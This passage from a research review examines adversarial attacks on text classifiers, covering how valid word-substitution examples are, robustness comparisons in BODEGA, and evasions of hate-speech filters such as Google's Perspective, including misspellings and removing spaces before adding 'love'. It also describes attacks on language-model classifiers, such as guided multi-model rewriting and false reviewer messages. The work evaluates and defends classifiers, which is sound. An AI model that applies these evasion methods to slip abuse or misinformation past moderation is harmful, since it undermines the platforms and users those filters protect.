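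Most of the gap between this result and InCrediblAE's probably comes from how each team chose its examples. BERT-ATTACK changed the BiLSTM's answer on about 350 fact-checking texts, and the researchers read only the 20 with the highest scores, roughly the top 6%. That score already rewards similarity to the original text, whereas the InCrediblAE organisers sampled at random. The BiLSTM is also the easiest classifier to fool, so an attack can often stop after one light edit, while the RoBERTa model had been trained on BERT-ATTACK's examples.

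The standard was also different, as "south Aleppo" would fail under the InCrediblAE instructions because a place name changed. If only the first three rows count, the share falls to 45 of 80 overall (56%) and 13 of 20 in fact-checking. The 82.5% therefore applies to the attack's best results, and multiplying it by a success rate for all texts would give much too high a figure.

### The case against word-replacing attacks

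Researchers who invented attacks said their examples passed human checks. Jin and colleagues wrote that TextFooler preserved meaning, grammar and the class that people would choose. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the Genetic attack, reported a study in which people classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Later evaluations were less favourable. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) combined automatic measures with human judgement and found that most attacks fooled the models they targeted, but often produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the label.

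The wording of the question can explain part of the disagreement. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* argues that people will call two passages "similar" if only a few words differ, even when the meaning has changed. In that study, people instead rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the Genetic attack 2.70, both below the paper's passing score of 4. In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

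The researchers then gave TextFooler stricter rules. Each new word needed a similarity of at least 0.90 to the word it replaced, the altered sentence needed a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. The table shows the results against BERT on three sets of reviews, including Yelp's reviews of local businesses.

| Test set | Success rate before | Success rate after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
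|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The rule on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, the success rate on MR rose from 10.6% back to 52.9%.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* goes further and concludes that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. Crowd workers judged 100 word replacements from each of four attacks, seeing each one with a few words of context rather than in the whole altered text. They rated whether the meaning survived on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The share of replacements scoring above 5 was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-ATTACK and 3% for BAE.

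To get from words to texts, the paper assumes that a text is valid only if every replacement in it is. If $p(i)$ is the share of examples with $i$ replacements and $q$ is the chance that one replacement is valid, then

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With $q = 0.24$, an example with one replaced word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% with two replaced words and 1.4% with three. The estimate of about 4% for TextFooler therefore depends mostly on examples with one or two replaced words.

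Multiplying the chances assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. The researchers admit that they are not, but argue that the estimate is still generous, partly because people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. But the estimate could also be too low, because some texts may contain several common words with good synonyms while others contain none. In the extreme case, where the replacements in a text are either all good or all bad, 24% of TextFooler's examples would be valid instead of 4%. Nobody rated the complete texts, so the figure of 96% to 99% is calculated from a model.

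Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the source of the bad replacements. They examined 26,600 words that PWWS had swapped in news items. Only about 20% of the new words were synonyms of the old word in the sense it had in that sentence, and 75% were synonyms of it in some other sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would fit, but the dictionary also lists "urge". Other sources of words did worse, and among 30 suggestions from BERT for a hidden word, an average of 0.08 were synonyms in the right sense. These counts rely on a dictionary and an automatic guess at each word's sense, so they leave out some replacements that a reader would accept.

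Similarity filters often accept word replacements that change a sentence's meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with their opposites, the Universal Sentence Encoder gave the sentences about the same similarity scores as when they used synonyms. Even random common words usually left the similarity above 0.80, and the minimum in many attacks is about 0.85 or lower.

### When people judge the label

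The results differ when people label the altered text without seeing the original. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about reviews of up to 50 words altered by nine attacks. Each person read five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, and never saw two versions of the same one. Their labels, positive or negative, matched the official ones for 71.9% of the altered texts. They disagreed with the official label on the other 28%, but also on 11% of the unaltered texts, so not all of the disagreement can be attributed to the attacks.

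People gave TextFooler's examples the correct label 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for the unaltered texts. But when they saw both versions, they rated how well the meaning was preserved at only 2.47 out of 4. Both results can be true because a film review can lose much of its detail and still be obviously negative. The labelling result weakens the claim that nearly all such attacks are invalid, at least for sentiment classification, where the label depends on the general tone. It doesn't weaken that claim for fact-checking, where the truth of a statement often depends on the details.

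The attacks also differed widely. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran four of them on IMDB reviews and had people rate the sentiment of the altered reviews. The table compares the two studies.

| Attack | Correct label, short reviews (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Sentiment kept, IMDB reviews (Mozes and colleagues) |
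|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 93% |
| Genetic, faster version | 84.2% | 86% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 82% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 82% |

Length probably explains some of the difference. People labeled BAE's short reviews correctly only slightly more often than chance, but a longer review has other sentences that express its opinion. TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies" in one IMDB review, and readers still gave the review the most negative rating. Mozes and colleagues also left out texts with a rating exactly in the middle, which may have raised their figures. People who judged SP-Attack's examples, which each change a single word, also mostly kept the original label.

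An author who wants to persuade people needs the altered text to sound natural as well as keep its label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that participants suspected a computer had altered 60% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21% of the originals. A false story that seems computer-altered may get past the filter but convince few readers.

### Can people write better examples?

If valid examples are rare only because programs choose words badly, people should do better. Mozes and colleagues tested this with 43 crowd workers and a RoBERTa classifier that was 93.8% accurate on IMDB. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. They saw which words mattered most to the classifier and how each edit changed its confidence, and they had to make at least 15 attempts per review.

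The workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of 170 reviews. When they had not needed to preserve anything, in an earlier exercise, they had managed 86%. Other people then judged that only 58% of the successful examples kept the sentiment. Multiplying the two figures gives

$$0.488 \times 0.58 \approx 28\%$$

By the same calculation, TextFooler's rate was 92%. The workers' examples were about as natural as the programs' and took far fewer queries. They averaged 11, compared with 515 for TextFooler, not counting the queries used to highlight important words.

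The result partly supports the sceptics, since even people trying to keep the meaning often failed when they could only swap words. But it also answers their strongest claim by showing that the classifier's weakness is real. After very few attempts, the workers produced examples that other readers accepted for more than a quarter of the reviews. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* supports the same conclusion, because TextFooler still succeeded on 5% to 14% of reviews under the strict rules. Those rules also reject some good examples. *BERT is Robust!* notes that workers accepted many replacements below the 0.90 and 0.98 limits.

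### Language models as judges

Reading hundreds of altered texts is slow, so some recent attacks, such as CAMOUFLAGE, use a language model to check whether the meaning has changed. But automatic checks make mistakes. Cen and colleagues' check disagreed with human experts on one in eight pairs of original and rewritten claims.

An error rate of that size matters most when few examples are valid. Let $v$ be the true share of valid examples, $a$ the chance that the judge accepts a valid one and $b$ the chance that it accepts an invalid one. The share it accepts is then

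$$s = a v + b(1 - v), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{s - b}{a - b}$$

Suppose people check 200 examples by hand and find that a model accepts 95% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones. If the model accepts 40% of a new batch, the share of valid examples in that batch is only $(0.40 - 0.20)/(0.95 - 0.20) \approx 27\%$. Both acceptance rates can change with the attack and the task, so the tester needs a fresh hand-checked sample for each attack and task.

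Using the same check inside the attack and for the final evaluation is also risky, because an attack that keeps searching until its text passes a check will tend to find text that the check wrongly accepts. Chiang and Lee saw this happen with the stricter version of TextFooler, which used a program called LanguageTool to reject bad grammar but still often produced verbs in the wrong form. LanguageTool misses many of these errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of a set of correct news items, it reported an average of 0.97 errors.

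### A checking procedure

In a hypothetical example, a fact-checking classifier labels 340 of 400 claims correctly, and an attack changes its answer on 255 of those 340, a success rate of 75%.

The tester checks names and numbers first, because changes to them are common and a program can find them. The program lists the names, dates, quantities and negations in each original and its altered version, and flags any pair whose lists differ. Suppose it flags 40 pairs. The tester reads each one with its evidence and finds that the correct label has changed in 30. Removing those 30 leaves 225 pairs.

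The tester then draws a random sample from the 225. Taking the highest-scoring examples would repeat the bias in BODEGA's manual analysis. If judges accept a share $s$ of a sample of $n$ texts, the margin of error is about

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

If people check a random sample of 100 altered texts, the estimated share that keep their meaning has a 95% margin of error of at most 10 percentage points either way. With 400 texts, the margin is at most 5 points. A sample of 100 is enough to tell an attack that mostly keeps the meaning from one that mostly changes it, but not to rank two attacks that differ by a few points.

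The next step is blind relabelling. The tester mixes the 100 altered claims with 100 unaltered ones from other texts, so that nobody sees two versions of the same claim, and removes any highlighting. Three people read each claim with its evidence and label it by the rules used to label the original dataset. The majority label is final.

Suppose that the judges give the official label to 92 of the unaltered claims and 78 of the altered ones. The formula for imperfect judges applies here too. With two classes, $a$ is 0.92. If the correct label has changed, the judges will give the old one only by mistake, so $b$ is about 0.08:

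$$v = \frac{0.78 - 0.08}{0.92 - 0.08} \approx 0.83$$

The corrected success rate is then

$$\frac{225 \times 0.83}{340} \approx 55\%$$

With the margin of error for 100 texts, it lies between roughly 49% and 62%. The correction also raises the classifier's accuracy under attack from 21% to 38%. For the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the same formula gives a valid share of about 78%, while they observed 71.9%.

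A report should give both the raw and the corrected success rates and name the standard that the judges applied. If the altered text must also have the same meaning as the original, a separate group can compare some of the pairs with the differences highlighted, as in InCrediblAE. The tester should also rerun the attack, with names and numbers locked, on the claims whose altered versions were judged invalid. An attack normally stops at the first version that changes the classifier's answer, so these claims may still have valid altered versions that the search never reached.

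## What the tests show about common classifiers

Invalid examples inflate the success rate of any attack, but comparing classifiers can still be useful if they are all tested with the same attacks on the same texts. BODEGA allows such a comparison for a BiLSTM, BERT and two sizes of Gemma. In its results, the more accurate models are sometimes, but not always, harder to fool.

### Accuracy is a poor guide

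In the table, the first number is the classifier's F-score on unaltered texts. The second is the BODEGA score of the best targeted attack, so a higher second number means a more vulnerable classifier.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.53 |
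| Fact-checking | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.94 / 0.41 | 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.97 / 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.41 | 0.72 / 0.44 |

The BiLSTM was the least accurate and the most vulnerable on every task. Among the other three, accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. On fact-checking, Gemma 7B was slightly more accurate than BERT, yet the best attack scored 0.52 against Gemma 7B and 0.41 against BERT. On partisan news, the two were about equally accurate, but the best attack scored 0.31 against Gemma 7B and 0.57 against BERT. It also used more queries per article on Gemma 7B (2,313) than on BERT (754).

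Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer language models are often more vulnerable than their predecessors, and that a smaller model may be the better choice where people have reason to attack it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because some of the targeted tests are small. If the test texts have the same class balance as the full datasets, these tests cover at most about 122 propaganda sentences and 136 rumour threads. With so few texts, two scores can easily differ by 0.06 by chance, and BERT's lead over Gemma 7B on these tasks is 0.03 and 0.05. Only the fact-checking result clearly favours BERT. In the untargeted tests, Gemma 7B did better than BERT on partisan news (0.45 against 0.60) and propaganda (0.44 against 0.50).

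An attack's success also depends on the kind of edit it makes. For two targeted attacks, this table shows the share of non-credible texts that the BiLSTM and BERT caught before the edits but missed afterward.

| Task | Misspellings (DeepWordBug): BiLSTM / BERT | Word replacement (BERT-ATTACK): BiLSTM / BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 47% / 20% | 96% / 95% |
| Propaganda | 72% / 64% | 94% / 79% |
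| Fact-checking | 64% / 27% | 85% / 62% |
| Rumours | 91% / 56% | 95% / 69% |

On partisan news and fact-checking, misspellings worked less than half as often against BERT as against the BiLSTM. Both models use the same tokeniser, so they split a misspelt word into the same fragments. BERT's advantage probably comes from its pretraining, which included far more of these fragments than the BiLSTM's training did. Pretraining gave BERT almost no protection against word replacement in long articles.

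Fazla and colleagues found that most of BeamAttack's successful examples changed only one word. Examples with one to three changed words were most common against the BiLSTM, less common against BERT and least common against RoBERTa. The order was reversed for examples with four or more changed words. This is to be expected, because BeamAttack usually succeeds eventually, so most texts that can't be attacked with a few changes become successful examples with more.

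Among more recent models, too, higher accuracy does not always mean greater robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports tests of 41 models that sorted requests to a digital assistant by what the user wanted. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean text, at 71.8%, but random typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many percentage points as they did for its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. Among the 28 models with competitive accuracy, converting the text to lower case made no difference, and removing punctuation made almost none. The typos in this test were not chosen to do the most damage, so an attacker could probably lower accuracy further.

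*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial models with almost the same accuracy on one set of social media posts, GPT-5.1 (83.9%) and Gemini 2.5 (84.8%). After each answer, the model received a false message from a supposed human reviewer who disagreed with it. The most damaging kind of message cut GPT-5.1's accuracy by about 21 percentage points and Gemini's by 41. The posts did not change, so these are not adversarial examples, but a developer who chose between the models by their initial accuracy alone would have missed this large difference.

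### Whether a larger model helps

BODEGA cannot isolate the effect of size, because its classifiers differ in design and training text. Przybyła and colleagues also fine-tuned all of BERT's parameters but, to save computing power, trained only a small set of added weights for Gemma. The fairest comparison is between the two Gemma models. The larger one was much more robust on partisan news, slightly more robust on propaganda and slightly less robust on the other two tasks. The differences on the three tasks other than partisan news are small enough to be chance.

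Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, designed a better test of how model size affects robustness. They used Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same way, and turned each one into a classifier with 20,000 labelled examples per task. The classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Their main attack uses the model's gradient to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a text.

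On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Even the smallest Pythia model was 98% accurate on this task, so high accuracy did not mean a model was hard to fool. In an artificial task, the classifier had to decide whether the first word of a text was longer than the second. Accuracy rose from about 88% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, but robustness did not improve.

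Results for Qwen2.5, a newer family, were also mixed, with larger versions resisting the attack better on film reviews but not on spam. Resistance varied less with size than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's very large training set, much of it written by larger models, also reduced the differences.

These attacks differ from the ones a platform is most likely to face, because the added tokens can look like nonsense and choosing them by gradient requires a copy of the model. Howe and colleagues cite another study that replaced words instead and found that larger models did somewhat better. A developer still cannot assume that a larger model will be more robust on a particular task.

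### Long articles and rumour threads

A long article gives an attacker many places to edit. Articles also tend to repeat their message, so changing one sentence leaves the overall meaning intact. Of the texts BERT had caught, BERT-ATTACK got 95% of the partisan articles past the classifier but only 62% of the fact-checking texts.

The altered articles kept 96% of their characters on average. A 709-word article has roughly 4,200 characters, so 4% is about 170 characters, enough to replace perhaps 25 or 30 words. In the propaganda task, the attacker changed an average of 8% of a sentence of about 130 characters, which is one or two words. The attacker therefore makes many more edits in an article, but the altered article is closer to the original.

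BERT-ATTACK needs many queries to the classifier. Against BERT, it used 754 per article and 100 per propaganda sentence. Some of the queries on long articles are wasted, because an attack that tests every word also tests words beyond BERT's 512-token limit, which don't affect its output.

Threads in the rumour-detection task looked like the hardest texts to attack mainly because credible threads are hard to flip. BERT-ATTACK changed 44% of BERT's decisions when it started from all threads, and 69% when it started from threads BERT had correctly labelled as rumours. Credible threads are probably harder to flip because they make up most of the training data.

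Keeping the meaning of a thread is harder. Przybyła and colleagues note that the replies often go off topic and do not repeat the first post, so changing one word in that post can alter what the whole thread is about. BLEURT may also work badly on tweets, so the low scores for rumours could partly reflect poor measurement.

Misspellings avoid much of this problem. DeepWordBug, which did poorly in most of BODEGA's tests, had the highest targeted score on rumours against both the BiLSTM and BERT. BERT-ATTACK got more threads past BERT, but its replacements changed the meaning more. Typos are also common on social media, so they may not seem strange to readers.

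### When one digit changes the claim

Fact-checking texts are short, and almost any detail can decide the label. In BODEGA, changing a punctuation mark or a year could flip the BiLSTM's prediction. A good fact-checking classifier has to ignore edits to punctuation but respond to edits that change facts, such as a year.

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested both abilities in commercial and open language models. They took 864 numerical claims from fact-checking sites and asked each model whether each claim was true, given its evidence. They then altered the numbers. Some edits, such as writing "12" as "twelve" or replacing "25 percent" with "between 20 and 30 percent", left a true claim true, while others made it false. They checked the altered claims by hand. The table shows the share of correct answers when the prompt contained no examples.

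| Model | Unaltered true claims | Still true: number in words | Still true: a range | Now false: random number | Now false: wrong number in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 77% | 73% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 80% | 55% | 91% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 80% | 44% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 86% | 70% | 91% | 69% |

Writing a correct number in words made hardly any difference. Ranges did far more harm, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected more than half of the true claims that contained one. Some of these rejected claims may not be adversarial examples, since a strict fact-checker could object that the range made the claim too vague.

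The models labeled most claims with false numbers as false, but they still labeled between 3% and 11% of those with random numbers as true. That share rose to between 14% and 31% when the wrong number was written in words. GPT-5 did well in the last two columns partly because it was more likely to label any claim false, which also explains its low score on unaltered true claims.

Replacing the digits with "#" signs caused the largest falls in accuracy in the study, and no model in the table was then right more than 26% of the time. Aarnes and Setty counted "false" as the correct answer here, but a claim with a hidden number is impossible to check and not necessarily false, so this result is weaker evidence than the others. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (October 2026) still describes numerical claims as especially hard for the strongest models, although the studies it cites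 as evidence are from 2023 to 2025.

### Surface cues and rare wording

A classifier learns whatever features distinguish the classes in its training texts, including those irrelevant to the correct label, such as tone. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) found that detectors tended to label neutral articles real and often labelled emotional ones fake. A language model can therefore make a false story more likely to pass as real by rewriting it in a neutral tone, without changing its claims. Przybyła and colleagues similarly suggest that propaganda classifiers rely on style, because replacing words with close synonyms was often enough to fool the BiLSTM.

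Another explanation concerns rare wording. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, counted how often each word, and each sequence of two, three or four words, occurred in a classifier's training texts. A text with $L$ words contains $m = L - n + 1$ sequences of length $n$. If $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_m$ are their counts in the training texts, the average frequency for the text is

$$\bar{c} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m}{m}$$

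The researchers ran six word-replacing attacks, including PWWS, TextFooler and HotFlip, on film reviews and news items. They compared word frequency before and after each successful attack.

| Length of sequence | Became rarer | Stayed the same | Became more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 2 words | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 3 words | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 words | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

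Pairs of words fit the pattern best because a common word can still be unusual in its context. In "even very small children will be impressed by this tired retread", one attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning". "Stunning" was more common in the training texts, with 22 occurrences against 6 for "impressed". But "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occurred there, while "be impressed" occurred once and "impressed by" four times. Many four-word sequences had the same frequency before and after the attack only because neither the old nor the new sequence appeared in the training texts.

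These percentages do not prove that rare wording causes the errors. Even random replacements would usually make a text's wording rarer, because most words in an ordinary text are common and a list of synonyms contains many rare ones. In a second experiment that addresses this problem, Lu and colleagues made two random variants of each film review, one with rarer wording and one with more common wording, without looking for versions that fooled the classifier. A small neural network did about as well on the more common wording as on the originals, but worse on the rarer wording.

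Rarity is only part of the explanation. The words that Xu and colleagues found most able to flip BERT's answers include "never", which is common everywhere, and "Linux", which is common in technology news. These words probably work because they are strong evidence for the wrong class, whereas a rare word may work because it provides too little evidence for the right one. A defender would look for the common words by checking how strongly words are linked to labels, and for the rare ones by checking for gaps in the training texts.

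### Each Arabic model has its own weak point

Gaps in training texts also help explain why added diacritics ruined AraBERT's accuracy on Arabic tweets but hardly affected MARBERT's. The other attacks by Alajmi and colleagues make it less clear that MARBERT is the most robust of the five Arabic classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy before attack | Dialect spellings | Word replacement | Conjunctions | Paraphrases |
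|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 91% | 81% | 36% | 14% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 97% | 60% | 97.5% | 14% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 64% | 71% | 73.5% | 22% |
| mBERT | 87% | 65% | 48% | 83% | 28% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 80% | 50% | 55% | 11% |

MARBERT did best against new dialect spellings and replaced conjunctions, but lost 39 percentage points to word replacement and 85 to paraphrases. AraBERT was the weakest against replaced conjunctions and the strongest against word replacement. CaMeLBERT lost the most to dialect spellings, even though its training included dialects. The ranking of these models therefore depends on the kind of edit tested.

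AraBERT probably withstood word replacement well because the replacement words came from AraBERT itself. They were words it had rated as probable in that position, so they fit the patterns it had learned. The same effect may have helped BERT in BODEGA, where the most successful attack took its replacement words from BERT.

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points on average, which is probably too large a fall to take at face value. The paraphrases came from a program designed to summarise, and a summary can easily drop the words that made a tweet positive or negative. In the printed example, "a friend is one who comforts you in hard times" became little more than "the friend in hard times". All five models also received the same paraphrases, none tailored to fool them. If the paraphrases had only removed useful clues, a classifier choosing between two equally common labels should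 have been right about half the time, not 11% to 28%. Either paraphrasing changed the correct label of many tweets, or the test kept mainly the paraphrases that fooled the models.

Word replacement raises a similar doubt because, against every model except AraBERT, it altered well over half of a tweet's characters, far more than swapping in a few synonyms would.

### Moving to newer models

The Arabic evaluation appeared in 2026 but tested only BERT-type models. The frequency finding and the rankings of single words also come entirely from tests on BERT, related models and smaller networks. BODEGA's largest classifier is a Gemma model from 2024. These results may still apply to a platform that uses such models, but they are uncertain evidence about newer classifiers.

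*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial decision-making model that returns a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale, and writes no text. The benchmark has 862 questions in areas such as content moderation and customer support. For each question that Jev answered correctly, a program searched for an edit that would make Jev answer incorrectly. The program had access to Jev's probabilities, as in BODEGA's grey-box setting.

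| Edit | Query limit per question | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changed characters | 1,024 | 24.1% |
| Synonyms | 256 | 9.1% |
| A paraphrased sentence | 64 | 8.0% |

Sending the same question again without any edit gave a wrong answer 0.17% of the time, so the effects of the edits are real. But they are small, and Hu and colleagues say that such edits barely affect the model. A successful character edit took a median of 578 queries and a successful synonym edit 109, both well above a query budget of 50.

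The altered texts changed between 6% and 12% of the correct answers given by eight open models of the same kind. The researchers did not search for new edits against these models, so the models' true vulnerability is probably higher.

Jev's 9.1% can't be fairly compared with the 77% of decisions that BERT-ATTACK changed when it attacked BERT on fact-checking, because BODEGA counts an altered text even if its correct label has changed. By contrast, Hu and colleagues had language models review every edit and threw out 31% of the synonym versions and 27% of the character versions. When other researchers put strict limits on TextFooler, its success rate against BERT fell to between 5% and 14%, a range that includes Jev's result. The tasks and attacks differ, so Jev may still be harder to fool than BERT, but much of the gap between 9.1% and 77% may come from stricter checking.

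The way the researchers built the benchmark may also have favored Jev. For 586 of the 862 questions, the reference answer was the one Jev itself had given consistently over ten runs. Other language models agreed with nearly all of these answers, so most are probably right. But when a model answers a question the same way ten times, that answer is likely to be among the hardest to change.

Jev changed far more of its decisions when the attacker kept the original words and added text arguing for a wrong answer than when the attacker reworded the original. BODEGA's attacks mostly replace words or characters, so a good result against them is little evidence that a classifier can withstand this kind of addition.

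Models that classify by following a prompt resist simple edits too. *From Insight to Exploit* reports tests of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on tasks that included spam text messages and false political statements. PromptAttack, which makes fixed kinds of edits, such as typos and synonym swaps, succeeded on at most about 1% of texts in any task.

A guided attack with access only to the classifier's label did much better. One language model writes an explanation for the classifier's label, a second turns it into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth checks that the rewrite is still similar to the original. If the rewrite fails, the process repeats, up to eight times. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 52% of the spam messages and 65% of the political statements, and cost about seven cents per text. A cheaper version with fixed instructions succeeded on 25% and 63%, respectively.

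These rates probably include some invalid rewrites. Against Llama 3, the cheaper version often returned only short fragments of the original messages, yet Llama, which was also used to check the rewrites, rated them as very similar to the originals. Both versions succeeded on every political statement that Llama had classified correctly, which suggests that some of the rewrites changed the claim. GPT-4o's similarity ratings were more accurate, but no one relabelled the results by hand. Both models date from 2024, so the rates may differ for the models that platforms use now.

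## Tests on filters for hate speech and abuse

People disguise abusive posts every day, so testers of abuse filters can compare an attack program's edits with what users type. Testers also have to check whether a filter removes harmless posts, because an attack designed only to get abusive posts through won't reveal that error.

### Google's Perspective, 2017 to 2026

In February 2017, Google and its unit Jigsaw launched Perspective, a free service that rates how "toxic" a comment is. Toxic here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. That same month, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They took nine phrases from Perspective's own demonstration page and altered the insulting words by hand, adding a dot or spaces, doubling a letter or swapping two. The scores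 fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. The researchers then restored the spelling and negated the insults. The phrases were now mostly harmless but still scored 65–84%.

The test was small and used hand-picked edits, and Perspective handled random misspellings better. But an edit that worked on a word in one phrase was likely to work on the same word in other phrases, so an abusive user could build up a dictionary of edits.

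By the next year, most of these edits had stopped working. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) submitted the same nine altered phrases to Perspective. Eight scored above 40%, the level below which Perspective labelled a comment unlikely to be toxic. The researchers then tried removing all the spaces and adding the word "love", as in "It'sstupidandwrong love". All nine phrases fell to 37% or lower.

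| Phrase (altered word) | 2017, original | 2017, altered | 2017, negated | 2018, same alteration | 2018, "love" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's stupid and wrong (stuipd) | 89% | 17% | 83% | 82% | 35% |
| They're stupid, it's getting warmer… (st.upid) | 86% | 2% | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| …you're an idiot (idiiot) | 84% | 20% | 73% | 94% | 35% |

Gröndahl and colleagues also rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from published papers and tested each against six simple text edits. Two of the classifiers read short sequences of characters, and five read whole words. The table gives the F-score on hateful texts for one classifier of each kind.

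| Edit | Character-based classifier | Word-based LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Swap letters inside words | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Replace letters with digits | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Add spaces inside words | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Remove all spaces | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Add 10 to 50 common words | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Without spaces, a word-based classifier treats the whole post as one unknown word, so adding "love" pushes its answer towards harmless. Removing the spaces and adding "love" cut the F-scores of all five word-based classifiers to 0.01 or less, while the two character-based ones fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. Adding harmless words works because classifiers in general weigh the evidence for each class, so a friendly word at the end of a post counts as evidence that it is harmless, even though the post is just as abusive.

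Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, also found that the 2017 edits no longer fooled Perspective. They tried look-alike letters, invisible characters and other edits on Perspective and an open-source classifier, and their best attack let 86.8% of hateful texts evade detection. Perspective sometimes returned no score for a heavily altered text. One of the paper's measures counts this as a successful attack, although a site could send such posts to a moderator. Although published in 2025, the paper describes a 2018 crime as happening "last year", so its tests probably date from about 2019.

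Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021, according to Jigsaw (2021). After a later update, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language, as they report in *Critical Perspectives*. The service closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service, and sites that relied on Perspective will need to test any replacement from scratch.

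### Functional tests

The negated phrases from 2017 exposed a kind of error that most attacks cannot find. An attack such as SP-Attack, which succeeded on 92.1% of texts in one hate-speech dataset, looks only for adversarial examples. Negating an insult reverses both conditions in their definition: the correct label $y$ changes, and the classifier fails if its answer $f$ stays the same:

$$y(x') \neq y(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = f(x)$$

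Functional tests can find both kinds of failure. A tester lists what a filter should be able to do, writes short cases for each item, and reports accuracy for each separately. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) did this for hate speech in *HateCheck*. To choose what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people from 16 organisations that deal with online hate. *HateCheck* has 29 tests with 3,728 cases. Eighteen tests contain different forms of hate, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble it, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and others from the same template.

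They ran the tests on two BERT classifiers, which they had trained on different sets of tweets, and on two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of cases each classified correctly.

| Kind of case | Hateful? | BERT, first set | BERT, second set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Yes | 87 | 76 | 100 | 5 |
| Negated hate ("No immigrant deserves to die") | No | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
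| Quotation that condemns hate | No | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| Reclaimed slur | No | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Neutral mention ("I live with two immigrants") | No | 21 | 59 | 84 | 100 |
| Swapped letters | Yes | 70 | 59 | 89 | 11 |
| Spaces between letters | Yes | 44 | 38 | 74 | 23 |
| Digits for letters | Yes | 48 | 44 | 68 | 16 |
| All 3,728 cases | | 63 | 60 | 77 | 33 |

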